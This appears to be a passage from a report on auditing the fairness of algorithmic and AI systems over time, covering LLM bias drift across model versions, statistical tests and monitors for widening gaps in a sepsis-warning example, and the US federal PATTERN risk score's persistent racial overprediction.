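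An auditor who found the gap in 2023 and assumed that all language models shared it would soon have been wrong about its direction. But the panel contains only one model from 2023, and Gao and colleagues compared different models rather than testing one model repeatedly. Their results show a change between generations of models, which may reflect how providers train them to behave.

Other work supports the view that some biases run in the same direction across models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, cites an evaluation by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates. It also cites tests in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry examined, whereas Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men. Different CVs and instructions can evidently reverse a result even for closely related models. *A Scalable Entity-Based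 Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports a much larger audit that found consistent patterns across models, including a preference for Western companies.

The size of a bias can differ widely between models. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), the most biased of 11 models had 8.1 times the average bias of the least biased. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost asked 12 models to invent 10,000 people each and measured how strongly name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation predicted job, education, class and interests. On their scale, where 0 means no link and anything above 1 is very high, the average for OpenAI's main models fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. Inventing characters is a very different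 task from screening applicants, but the rise after GPT-4o is a reason not to assume that a newer model is fairer.

An auditor can reasonably make a first guess that a model's successor will be biased in the same direction, but not that the bias will be the same size. Even the direction can change over a few years, as it did for race, so evidence about a class of models also needs a date.

### What system cards can establish after release

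Providers publish much of their test evidence in system cards, reports that accompany a model and describe its evaluations. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether an outsider could connect these reports to the models that nine providers were serving. Seven providers published quantitative safety results, and six documented new evaluations at major releases. Only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes, which is where a change between releases would appear.

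None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the report. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match either to a dated snapshot that customers can request. Anthropic came closest, because its card for Claude Opus 4.7 identifies the final released snapshot. But some of the results in that card are the highest scores from several internal versions, and customers cannot check that the model they reach is the released snapshot.

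Abraham and Bucknall scored safety reporting in general. None of their 29 questions concerns bias, so their figures do not measure how many system cards include bias tests, or whether any provider repeats them on a model already in use. The figures do show that a bias result in a system card is evidence about a particular release. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant under the same name in February 2026 to improve its style and quality, so a customer relying on an earlier bias test would have had to repeat it to learn whether the result still held.

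Providers' terms of use may discourage outsiders from filling this gap. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking, while the other five forbid using the service to build competing products, a ban that a provider might or might not apply to an academic auditor. The retirement of models is a firmer obstacle, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of every model it releases publicly, so it could in principle make an old model available for a second audit.

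### Version records and audits triggered by changes

Both papers propose testing again when the model changes, not only on a fixed schedule like New York City's, which accepts an audit for a year. Facchini wants every response labelled with the version that produced it, and wants organisations to run a new audit whenever there is a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the version record. Auditors should also keep their exact prompts and test both the decision and the amount, which would have revealed the shift in DeepSeek's bias.

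Abraham and Bucknall would make a provider's obligations depend on the type of change. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component around the model, such as a safety filter or the provider's standing instructions, would require a logged disclosure. They would also protect good-faith benchmarking from contractual penalties. They leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much, so a regulator would have to include fairness explicitly.

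Providers could supply better version records. At present, a deployer can record only what the provider chooses to return. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available. An auditor can therefore confirm that a model is identical to the one tested. Such records would also help deployers keep the records expected under the OECD's accountability principle.

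A version record would still miss some changes. Claude Fable 5.1's reported version was the same in September and October 2026, but its elite premium almost doubled in euros. Nothing in its responses or in Anthropic's announcements would have triggered a new audit, so a deployer also needs to test at regular intervals. These tests need not take long, since Claude's October run of 5,400 calls on the original pitch took just over an hour.

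A deployer that finds a wider gap has fewer options than Amsterdam had. It can reword its instructions, move to another model or stop using the system, but it can't retrain a hosted model or make the provider restore last year's version. An organisation that runs a model with openly published weights on its own computers can retrain it or return to an earlier version, and an audit of the model still applies until the organisation changes it.

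## What it takes to detect and correct a widening gap

Facchini could repeat an audit of a language model within about an hour, because the test used invented founders and didn't require true outcomes. A hospital checking whether a warning model still finds sick patients equally well in two groups can use only its own patients, and must wait to see which of them fall ill.

Suppose a hospital network uses a model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five per cent of its patients develop sepsis. Nine-tenths of them belong to group A and one-tenth to group B. At release the model caught 80% of sepsis cases in each group, but it now catches only 70% in group B. To detect and correct this gap, the network has to choose a metric, decide how large a gap to tolerate, and find out who belongs to each group and who had sepsis. It then has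 to test repeatedly, interpret the results, make a correction and test again.

### The metric and the tolerated gap

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, chooses the metric by comparing the harm of each kind of error. For sepsis, it recommends the share of cases missed (one minus the true positive rate, or sensitivity) at a fixed alarm rate. In septic shock, each hour's delay in effective treatment is associated with an average fall in survival of roughly 7.6%, whereas a false alarm takes up staff time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The alarm rate has to be fixed because a model can catch more cases in any group just by raising more alarms.

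Two samples will almost never show exactly equal sensitivities, so the network also needs a limit on the gap it will tolerate. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) ask whether the true gap is larger than such a limit, δ. The network can't get δ from statistics, but it can base it on the harm a gap would cause. If group B has 300 sepsis cases a year, a gap of 5 percentage points means 15 more missed cases than at parity. The network should set the limit before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose one that the model already meets.

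### How many cases a test needs

The simplest test asks whether there is any gap at all. Only patients who had sepsis count towards sensitivity, so the number of positives in the smaller group largely determines what the test can detect. By convention, a test may have a 5% chance of finding a gap that does not exist, and should have an 80% chance of finding a real gap of a stated size. The second figure is the test's power. For sensitivities p₁ and p₂ with average p, the number of positives needed in each group is

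n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.70, the sum in the brackets is about 1.71. Its square is 2.93, and dividing by 0.01 gives 293 sepsis cases per group. At a 5% base rate, the network needs outcomes for about 5,900 patients in each group. Since group B is a tenth of all patients, about 59,000 patients must pass through the wards to include that many from group B.

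| Base rate | Smaller group's share of patients | Patients needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 12,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 59,000 |
| 5% | 1% | 590,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 290,000 |

These totals are somewhat too high when the groups are unequal, because the formula uses only 293 cases from group A, which would by then have supplied more than 2,600. Using all of them lowers the 59,000 to between 31,000 and 36,000, depending on the version of the formula. Smaller gaps take many more cases to detect. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 takes 1,094 positives per group, nearly four times as many.

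A network with 20,000 patients a year would need about three years to reach 59,000, and group B would receive worse warnings throughout. For smaller groups, collecting enough cases can take longer than the model stays in use. Ten years of surgery at US veterans' hospitals would have produced slightly fewer than 293 pneumonia cases among Native American and Alaska Native patients. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 217,672 mammography images, of which only 19 were positives from American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The paper's model had an average sensitivity of about 68%. At that level, 19 positives could reliably reveal only a gap of about 30 points or more, and the minimum would be larger if several images came from the same patient.

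A test on a very small group will usually find no gap, whether or not the model is fair. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a method for auditing small subgroups certified the same 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling groups that are too small to test reliably "unresolved" and publishing the smallest gap the test could have found. An auditor can then collect more data, pool similar groups, or examine how the system makes decisions and which features it uses. Pooling can hide a gap if the model treats the pooled groups very differently.

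### Missing group membership

Many organisations do not know which group each person belongs to. The hospital that ran CHARTwatch, for example, had no reliable data on race. Privacy and discrimination law can discourage organisations from collecting or using such data. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) cites the EU's special protection for sensitive personal data and US employment law as reasons to keep group membership out of a model. But a fairness test needs to know group membership, and the EU's AI Act makes only a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias.

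The network could ask patients their ethnicity, but those who decline may differ from those who answer. Epic's Deterioration Index did worse on measures of bias for patients who had not disclosed their ethnicity, so leaving those patients out of the test would have hidden the problem.

Another option is to infer the group from a name or address. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes the gap look smaller:

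measured gap = true gap × (share of inferred B who are really B − share of inferred A who are really B)

If those shares among sepsis patients are 70% and 5%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.5 points, and the network needs about 2.4 times as many cases to detect it. The formula assumes that the model serves people whose group was guessed wrongly as well as it serves the rest of their true group, which may be false. If the model does worst for group B patients in poor neighbourhoods, and the network infers group from address, the patients labelled B will come disproportionately from those neighbourhoods. The measured gap could then be larger than the true one.

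An outside auditor can calculate most fairness metrics without individual records, using only the four counts in each group's confusion matrix. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports only totals for each group. Totals for very small groups can still identify people, so this approach works best for larger groups, where the statistics are also more reliable.

### Missing and late outcomes

A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that, for this reason, tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants. Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 630 repay. The group's true positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that the bank approved. That rate is 100% if none of the 300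 refused applicants would have repaid, and 68% (630 of 930) if all of them would have. Collecting data on more approved loans would not narrow that range.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes for people the bank refused. That model has to learn from people the bank accepted, so its predictions may be wrong for those it refused. Selection-rate parity avoids this problem because it doesn't require outcomes, but it is a different fairness commitment.

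Obtaining some of the missing outcomes at random is more reliable. A welfare office can investigate a random one in twenty of the applications its model did not flag and count each twenty times in the analysis. Amsterdam announced a pilot of random checks after abandoning Smart Check. To do the same, a bank would have to lend to some people it expects to default, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random.

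If hospital staff respond to a sepsis warning with antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm, even if the antibiotics prevented the sepsis. The model may then appear less accurate for a group whose warnings get a faster response.

Outcomes can also arrive late. If a score predicts reoffending within two years, a complete test can cover only decisions that are at least two years old. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) partly solves this problem for reoffending data. Its test compares racial groups at every point in the follow-up period, limits the chance of any false finding over the whole period, and identifies the earliest time an auditor can declare a disparity.

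### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The network will want to test every quarter. If the model is fair and each test uses new data with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% in the first year (1 − 0.95⁴) and 87% within ten years. An auditor who keeps adding cases and stops at the first significant result also raises the chance of a false alarm.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish monitors that are probably right on any single check from monitors that are probably right on all their checks. A monitor of the first kind will almost certainly make a mistake if it runs for long enough. One remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each successive check, but real gaps then take longer to detect.

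Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, instead treat the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the model is fair. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each round compares one sepsis patient from each group, and the bettor's wealth K changes as follows:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ × (Aₜ − Bₜ)]

Aₜ is 1 if the model caught the case from group A and 0 if it missed it, and Bₜ is defined the same way for group B. The stake λₜ must be chosen before the outcome is known. With a stake of 0.25, wealth rises by a quarter when the model catches the A case and misses the B case, falls by a quarter when the reverse happens, and otherwise stays the same.

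If the sensitivities are equal, the bettor expects neither to gain nor to lose. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 5%. An auditor who raises an alarm at that level can therefore check the bettor's wealth after every patient and stop at any time without pushing the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

With sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.70, the first result occurs in 24% of pairs and the reverse in 14%. At a stake of 0.25, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 225 pairs. That stake is close to the best one for this gap, but in practice the procedure has to learn the stake from earlier results, which takes extra cases.

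To tolerate a gap of 5 points, Chugg and colleagues subtract 0.05 from the difference in each bet and run a second bet in the opposite direction. The alarm level rises to 40 because there are two bets. Even with the best stake, the network would then need about 1,100 pairs to show that a true gap of 10 points exceeds the limit. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found the same difficulty with a different sequential test, which was often inconclusive when the true gap was near the limit.

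In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting test kept false alarms at the intended rate, while repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many. The betting test can also reweight cases sampled at different rates, such as the welfare office's random checks. It can detect a gap that opens during use, but it might miss one that opens only briefly.

Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor quality, are simpler. Kundu and colleagues use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. To detect a fall in sensitivity, it updates a running total S after each batch of cases:

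Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k)

Here m is the batch's sensitivity, μ the expected sensitivity and k a small allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose μ is 0.80, k is 0.02 and each batch has 64 sepsis cases from group B, so m has a standard deviation of 0.05. The chart raises an alarm when S falls below −0.20, which is four standard deviations below zero. A batch at 0.70 lowers S by 0.08, so three such batches in a row trigger the alarm, but one alone does not.

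A chart of group B's sensitivity can show that the model has become worse for group B, but not that the gap has widened, because group A's sensitivity may have fallen too. The network could instead chart the gap itself. When Roy and colleagues did this with simulated patients, false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated population they used than on the disease. An alarm level tuned on one population did not work for another. Unlike the betting test, a chart that runs indefinitely will also eventually raise a false alarm.

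Runtime monitors calculate a metric as decisions arrive. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) lets a user write a fairness rule in one line, such as an alarm when two groups' false positive rates differ by more than a set amount. The developers applied it to a public EU database of moderation decisions. On the Google Play Store in December 2025, software consistently handled more than 90% of moderation decisions on English and Italian content, but often less than 80% on German content, except at weekends. That test needed neither true outcomes nor sensitive data about individuals. Because the alarm compares an estimate with a limit, chance variation in small groups can trigger it unless the user adds a statistical safeguard.

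The network also has to decide which groups to monitor. It can run a separate test for each, dividing the 5% by the number of groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which applies sequential tests to people's own reports of harm, finds that this correction delays detection only modestly.

### Deciding what a result means

A test can show that the gap is above the limit, show that it is below the limit, or be inconclusive. If the network treats an inconclusive result as a pass, it has an incentive to collect little data. The network could instead require the whole margin of error to lie below the limit before it calls the model fair. This would put the burden of proof on the system, as Amsterdam did.

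The numerical settings used to run a model can change whether it passes a fairness test when the result is near the limit. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), 6 of the 17 results whose margin of error included the limit of 0.05 switched between pass and fail when the settings changed, while none of the other 43 did.

The network needs to know what caused a gap before correcting it. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. It describes a breast screening system that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography scanner, although the AI model had not changed. The appropriate remedy was to set new cut-offs for that software version. If doctors had instead started to define the disease differently,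 the network would first have had to decide which definition the model should predict.

### Recalibration, retraining, new cut-offs and withdrawal

Recalibration is the mildest correction. Fitting one correction to everyone favours the larger group, as happened with the surgical models, so the network could recalibrate separately for each group. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, this made scores more accurate but reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs. Setting a separate cut-off for each group reduced the gap in all 48, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. Recalibration makes a score of 30% correspond to a 30% risk, but it does not ensure that the model catches the same share of cases in each group.

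Retraining can help when the model has become worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones in group B, which neither recalibration nor a new cut-off can fix. It needs enough recent cases from group B, and may open other gaps. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used data on 1.35 million loans to test rules for choosing between these options. Their rule does nothing when the data have changed little, recalibrates after a moderate change if the scores have become inaccurate, and retrains after a severe one. This cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, but made the model modestly worse at ranking borrowers. The rule monitors only overall performance, so it could do nothing while a gap widened in a small group.

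Separate cut-offs work immediately, but closing the gap in sensitivity this way can open a gap in false positive rates. Suppose the model falsely flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups, and that the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. To raise group B's sensitivity from 70% to 80%, the network would have to accept a false positive rate of about 17% in that group, while group A's stayed at 10%. Among 6,000 group B patients, staff would find 30 more sepsis cases and answer about 380 more false alarms.

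If no correction works, or the network cannot tell whether one has, the remaining option is to withdraw the model. This makes sense only if the alternative is better, so the network needs evidence on how well staff recognise sepsis in each group without the model.

### Models trained to stay fair

Some researchers try to build models whose fairness survives a change in the data. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define a fair model as one whose overall results stay the same when the mix of groups changes. If a model selects 80% of group A and 40% of group B, its overall selection rate is

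0.80 − 0.40 × (group B's share)

The overall rate falls from 80% when everyone is in group A to 40% when everyone is in group B. It would stay constant as the mix changes only if the two groups had equal rates. The method trains models on data reweighted to represent different mixes, then combines the models to keep the overall rate near a target. With enough data, it guarantees with high probability that the rate will stay within a calculated distance of the target for every mix in a chosen range.

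The version for selection rates assumes that the distribution of people's features and outcomes stays the same within each group, and that only the groups' shares change. Under that assumption, the gap between the groups would stay the same for any fixed model, so the new guarantee concerns the overall rate. It does not cover a rising base rate in one group, which is what opened a selection gap in the earlier worked example.

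In a test on US census data, the researchers trained models on data from California and applied them to 11 other states. Their method kept selection rates closest to the target in all 11, though the rates still varied because the states differed in more than their mix of groups. On another dataset, the method lost more accuracy than rival methods when it enforced selection-rate parity.

Ehyaei and colleagues certify a model if its fairness gap would stay below a limit under any change in the data up to a set size. They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of data points into another. They also prove conditions under which a certificate calculated from a sample holds for the wider population.

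Their certificate allows people's features to change but assumes that the outcome labels and group records are correct and that the groups' shares and base rates stay fixed. It would not cover a recession that raises defaults in one group, or a new team of investigators who judge fraud differently, as may have happened in Amsterdam. Someone also has to choose how large a change the certificate covers, and it gives no protection against larger ones.

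Neither guarantee replaces monitoring. A network with such a certificate would still have to check that the certificate's assumptions held. It could do part of this before outcomes were known, by tracking the mix of groups and the distribution of features.

### The objection that parity can make results worse

A gap can also close without benefiting anyone. In the sepsis example, the network could raise the cut-off for group A until the model caught only 70% of that group's sepsis cases. The model would then miss 270 more cases among 54,000 group A patients. It would raise fewer false alarms, but no additional patient in group B would get a warning. A model that gives everyone the same score satisfies many fairness criteria but is useless. In one comparison by Taturyan and colleagues, the least unfair model produced by a variant of their own method did this.

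This is a good objection to making a zero gap the only goal. The network can avoid much of the problem by requiring that a correction improve results for group B without making them worse for group A. It may still have to accept some loss of overall accuracy. The lower cut-off for group B produces about 13 false alarms for each additional case found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of a false alarm. Overall accuracy ignores this comparison because it counts every error equally.

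Making a system fairer does not always make it much less accurate. Taturyan and colleagues compared methods for equalising true positive rates on a standard income dataset, and the methods' accuracies were all within half a percentage point of one another. Better data or a new feature can also improve predictions for one group without affecting another.

A second objection is that separate cut-offs treat people differently because of their group. Two patients with the same score could get different responses, and in employment or lending such a rule may be unlawful. A defender can reply that if the same score means a different risk in each group, a single cut-off already treats patients with equal risk differently. This reply justifies correcting scores that are wrong for one group. It is weaker when the scores are well calibrated in both groups and the cut-offs differ only to equalise sensitivity,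 because the network then responds differently to patients with the same risk.

The network can avoid this conflict by using group membership to train and test the model but not to make decisions about individual patients. Both robust methods described above work this way, but the correction may be less complete because the model cannot adjust directly for a patient's group.

### Checking the correction

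After a correction, the network has to test again on patients whose data it did not use to make the correction. An audit can easily show an improvement that did not happen. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits of whether updating a model had changed the gap in true positive rates, each covering ten periods of 1,250 cases. With one common way of calculating the margin of error, 78 audits reached a correct firm conclusion and 3 a wrong one. A different calculation on the same data gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 that reported a reduction that had not occurred. In one simulated audit, the gap appeared to have fallen by 1.9 points when it had grown by 2.1.

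The network can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how large an improvement must be to count. It can also run the old model silently on the same new patients, which shows whether a better result came from the correction or from a change in the patients. The network still has to wait for enough cases. If detecting a 10-point gap took three years, confirming that a correction had halved that gap would take longer.

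## The US federal prison risk score that must be retested every year

The First Step Act, which became law in December 2018, requires the Department of Justice to review, validate and publish each year the system it uses to predict which federal prisoners will reoffend. This includes testing the system for fairness. The system relies on a risk score called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which prisons have used since January 2020. US federal prisons released about 42,000 people in 2024, enough for a fairness test to detect a gap of a few percentage points in a single year's releases.

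The department has published four reviews, and the last three found that PATTERN overstates Black prisoners' risk of rearrest compared with white prisoners'. The gap for Black men grew from one year's releases to the next, and the department has not removed it.

### What the score decides

Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in which they take part in approved programmes. The credit brings forward their supervised release or their move to a halfway house or home confinement. Prisoners at minimum or low risk earn 15 days instead of 10 if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. Over 24 of these 30-day periods, or about two years, they earn 120 more days. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before using their credits, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Some convictions, including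 many for violence, make a prisoner ineligible for credits.

PATTERN has 15 items and four scales. Men and women each have one scale for general recidivism and one for violent recidivism. General recidivism means any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, apart from minor traffic offences. A prisoner's overall risk level is the higher of the two results.

On the general scale for men, age adds up to 35 points and criminal history up to 40, while completing 11 or more programmes subtracts 12. A total of 5 or less is minimum risk, 6 to 39 is low, 40 to 54 is medium, and 55 or more is high. Suppose a man of 28 has a moderate criminal record, an untreated drug problem and no high school diploma, and scores zero on everything else. He gets 28 points for his age and 16 for his record, for a total of 44, which is medium risk. A diploma would subtract 2 points and residential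 drug treatment 4, lowering his total to 38, which is low risk. Turning 30 would subtract 7 points and also make him low risk, even if he did neither.

Prisoners can improve their scores substantially without changing risk level. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, a prisoner's general score fell from 68 to 55 in a year, one point too high for medium risk. The prisoner's violent score fell from 44 to 40, but high risk on that scale starts at 32.

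### How the reviews test racial and ethnic neutrality

The Act requires each review to compare reoffending among "similarly classified prisoners" and identify unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired the criminologists Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to do this. They mainly test for differential prediction, which occurs when people with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their group. A tool without differential prediction satisfies the weaker form of calibration that Chouldechova used for COMPAS.

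For each scale, the reviewers fit an equation to the records of people released in a given year:

log-odds(rearrest) = a + b × score + c

The value of c depends on a person's racial or ethnic group and is zero for white people, the comparison group. If c is negative for Black men, they are rearrested less often than white men with the same score, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to white men. The reviewers convert c into an average difference in probability. They also fit a version in which the gap can vary with the score.

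Black men released in fiscal year 2019 were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be rearrested than white men with the same score. Judging by how steeply rearrests rise with the score, that gap is equivalent to about six or seven points on the scale. A Black man with 44 points was therefore about as likely to be rearrested as a white man with 37 or 38, but the Black man would be classified as medium risk and the white man as low risk.

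The test counts arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, it understates the overprediction.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) distinguishes differential prediction from differential impact, which is a difference between groups in the share of people assigned to each risk level. It gives priority to differential prediction, as the field currently does, but reports figures for both. In the 2019 cohort, the general scale rated 59% of Black men and 38% of white men as medium or high risk. It gave those ratings to 41% of the Black men and 19% of the white men who were not rearrested. Some of this gap in false positives would probably remain even if the same score meant the same risk for everyone, because 50.0% of the Black men and 43.2% of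 the white men were rearrested.

### Results for people released between 2014 and 2019

The reviews measure predictive accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Random guessing would give 0.5. The years are US fiscal years, which start in October.

| Review published | People tested, by year of release | Version | AUC across the four scales |
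|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | None, because the reviewers found errors first | 1.2 | Not retested |
| December 2021 | 2014–2015, 2016 and 2017 | 1.3 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| March 2023 | 2018 | 1.3 | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| August 2024 | 2019 | 1.3 | 0.75 to 0.78 |

The next table gives differential prediction on the general scales, in percentage points, relative to white people of the same sex. "Over" means the tool overpredicted the group's risk.

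| Group | Released 2014–2017 | Released 2018 | Released 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | No clear gap in 2014–2015, then 2 over, then 3 over | 5.0 over | 6.6 over |
| Hispanic men | Over, by less than in 2018 | 6.0 over | 4.3 over |
| Asian men | 5 to 8 over | 5.0 over | 9.3 over |
| Native American men | 12 to 15 under | 11.4 under | 12.5 under |
| Black women | 6 to 7 over | 6.9 over | 7.9 over |
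| Hispanic women | Over, by a similar amount | 4.6 over | 4.4 over |
| Asian women | Over, by a similar amount | 9.9 over, not significant | 9.9 over, not significant |
| Native American women | 12 to 15 under | 13.4 under | 11.1 under |

These cohorts are fairly comparable. From the second review on, the reviewers applied version 1.3 to old records, with the same points, the same three-year follow-up and the same comparison group. The department moved the boundaries between risk levels in 2022, but this does not affect the test, which uses scores rather than levels.

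The growth for Black men is real. The gap grew in every cohort, and each cohort included about 25,000 Black and white men, so the sampling error is roughly half a percentage point. Rearrest rates among men at medium or high risk also support this finding. Between the 2018 and 2019 cohorts, the rate fell from 70% to 66% for Black men but stayed at 72% for white men.

The other changes are less certain. The 2024 review describes the gap for Black women as continuing to worsen, but each cohort had only about 3,300 Black and white women, so a one-point change could easily be chance. The gap for Hispanic men may have narrowed. The tool greatly underpredicted risk for Native Americans throughout, with no clear trend.

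The gap for Black men grew mainly because their rearrest rate fell while their scores barely changed. Between the 2018 and 2019 cohorts, the average general score of Black men went from 43.1 to 42.8, but the share rearrested fell from 53.5% to 50.0%. The rate for white men fell by only 1.3 percentage points. The developers had set the score's point values using data on people released between 2009 and 2013, so the fixed values could not reflect the later fall in rearrests.

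The pandemic reduced ordinary contact between police and the public during part of the follow-up, which may have affected the later figures, but it cannot explain the whole gap. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the gap for Black men released in 2018 was already 6.9 points after one year. That year ended for all of them by September 2019, before the pandemic.

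On the violent scale, by contrast, PATTERN underpredicted rearrests among Black men, by 3.7 points in the 2018 cohort and 4.9 in the 2019 cohort. A prisoner's risk level is the higher of the two scales' results, so correcting only the general scale would help only people whom that scale alone puts at medium or high risk. They made up 7% of men and 12% of women in the 2019 cohort. Correcting the violent scale as well would raise the risk level of some Black men.

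A correction would also disadvantage Native American men. Of those rated minimum or low risk on the general scale, 53% were rearrested, compared with 26% of white men with the same ratings. More accurate scores would move more Native American men into the medium and high categories, which already held 65% of them.

### Errors found and corrected

The first review led to the clearest improvement. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported that prisons were using a scoring sheet with wrong point values for three items and one wrong boundary between risk levels. It also reported mistakes in the data used to set the points. For example, the developers had used people's age at release instead of their age at assessment, and had counted each day of work in prison industries as a separate completed programme.

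When the reviewers corrected the data, 37 of the 60 item weights changed. They applied the corrected tool to everyone in federal custody on 28 November 2020. About one prisoner in ten received a different risk level, and 4.2% of men and 4.5% of women moved between low and medium risk.

The Bureau of Prisons corrected the scoring sheet and reassessed 1,745 people, but it kept the old weights until the department adopted version 1.3 in April 2022. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes another problem, caused by scoring by hand. For more than 20% of prisoners, the risk level staff recorded differed from the one a computer calculated from the same records. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

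The first review missed the racial gap because it relied on the wrong measure. It said version 1.2 appeared "well-calibrated in terms of race and ethnic neutrality", citing AUCs between 0.75 and 0.80 for each racial group. But a group's AUC measures only how well the score ranks people within that group. If a tool added ten points to every Black prisoner's score, the AUC for Black prisoners would not change. When the reviewers later ran the differential prediction test on the original data for version 1.2, they found much the same gaps as in version 1.3.

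After a public consultation in 2019, before the annual reviews began, the department removed two items that people thought worsened racial disparities: age at first arrest, and whether someone had surrendered voluntarily to begin a sentence. Racial disparities remained in the later results.

### The gap that stayed

In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the boundary between low and medium risk on both general scales. More prisoners qualified for the higher rate of credit, and the racial disparities in who qualified narrowed for every group except Hispanic women, whose ratio did not change. Moving the boundary does not change how often people with a given score are rearrested, and the department acknowledged that the change would "not directly correct" the differential prediction.

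The National Institute of Justice also consulted eight experts in 2022, most of them academics, and the Department of Justice held two sessions with outside participants, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Sentencing Project and the federal public defenders. The institute reports that these participants urged the department to consider counting convictions instead of arrests, to be more open about the tool, and to give offences less weight as they age. They also questioned several overlapping measures of prison discipline, which can count the same incident against someone more than once.

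Measuring reoffending by convictions instead of arrests could reduce the gap if part of the gap comes from arrests that never lead to a conviction. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a conviction measure. A year later the National Institute of Justice could not say when the data would be ready. It also called differential prediction its "leading concern" about PATTERN, as it had in the previous review.

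Both of those reviews also contain a smaller discrepancy. The bureau scores prisoners on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as if they were already enrolled, while the reviewers' version does not. This affected 9.7% of men released in 2018. The difference is only one point on the men's scales, but it means the reviewers tested a slightly different tool from the one in use.

Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) reached similar conclusions in an academic journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*. They found that PATTERN was highly predictive for all five racial and ethnic groups but overpredicted reoffending for some and underpredicted it for others. They call their study the first external validation of the tool, but two of the three also conducted the government's reviews, so it adds little independent confirmation.

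### Late and missing reviews

The second review came 11 months after the first, the third 15 months after that, and the fourth another 17 months later. As of 18 January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of reviews had nothing on PATTERN more recent than August 2024. The department appears to have published no review since then, which means it missed 2025 and probably 2026 as well.

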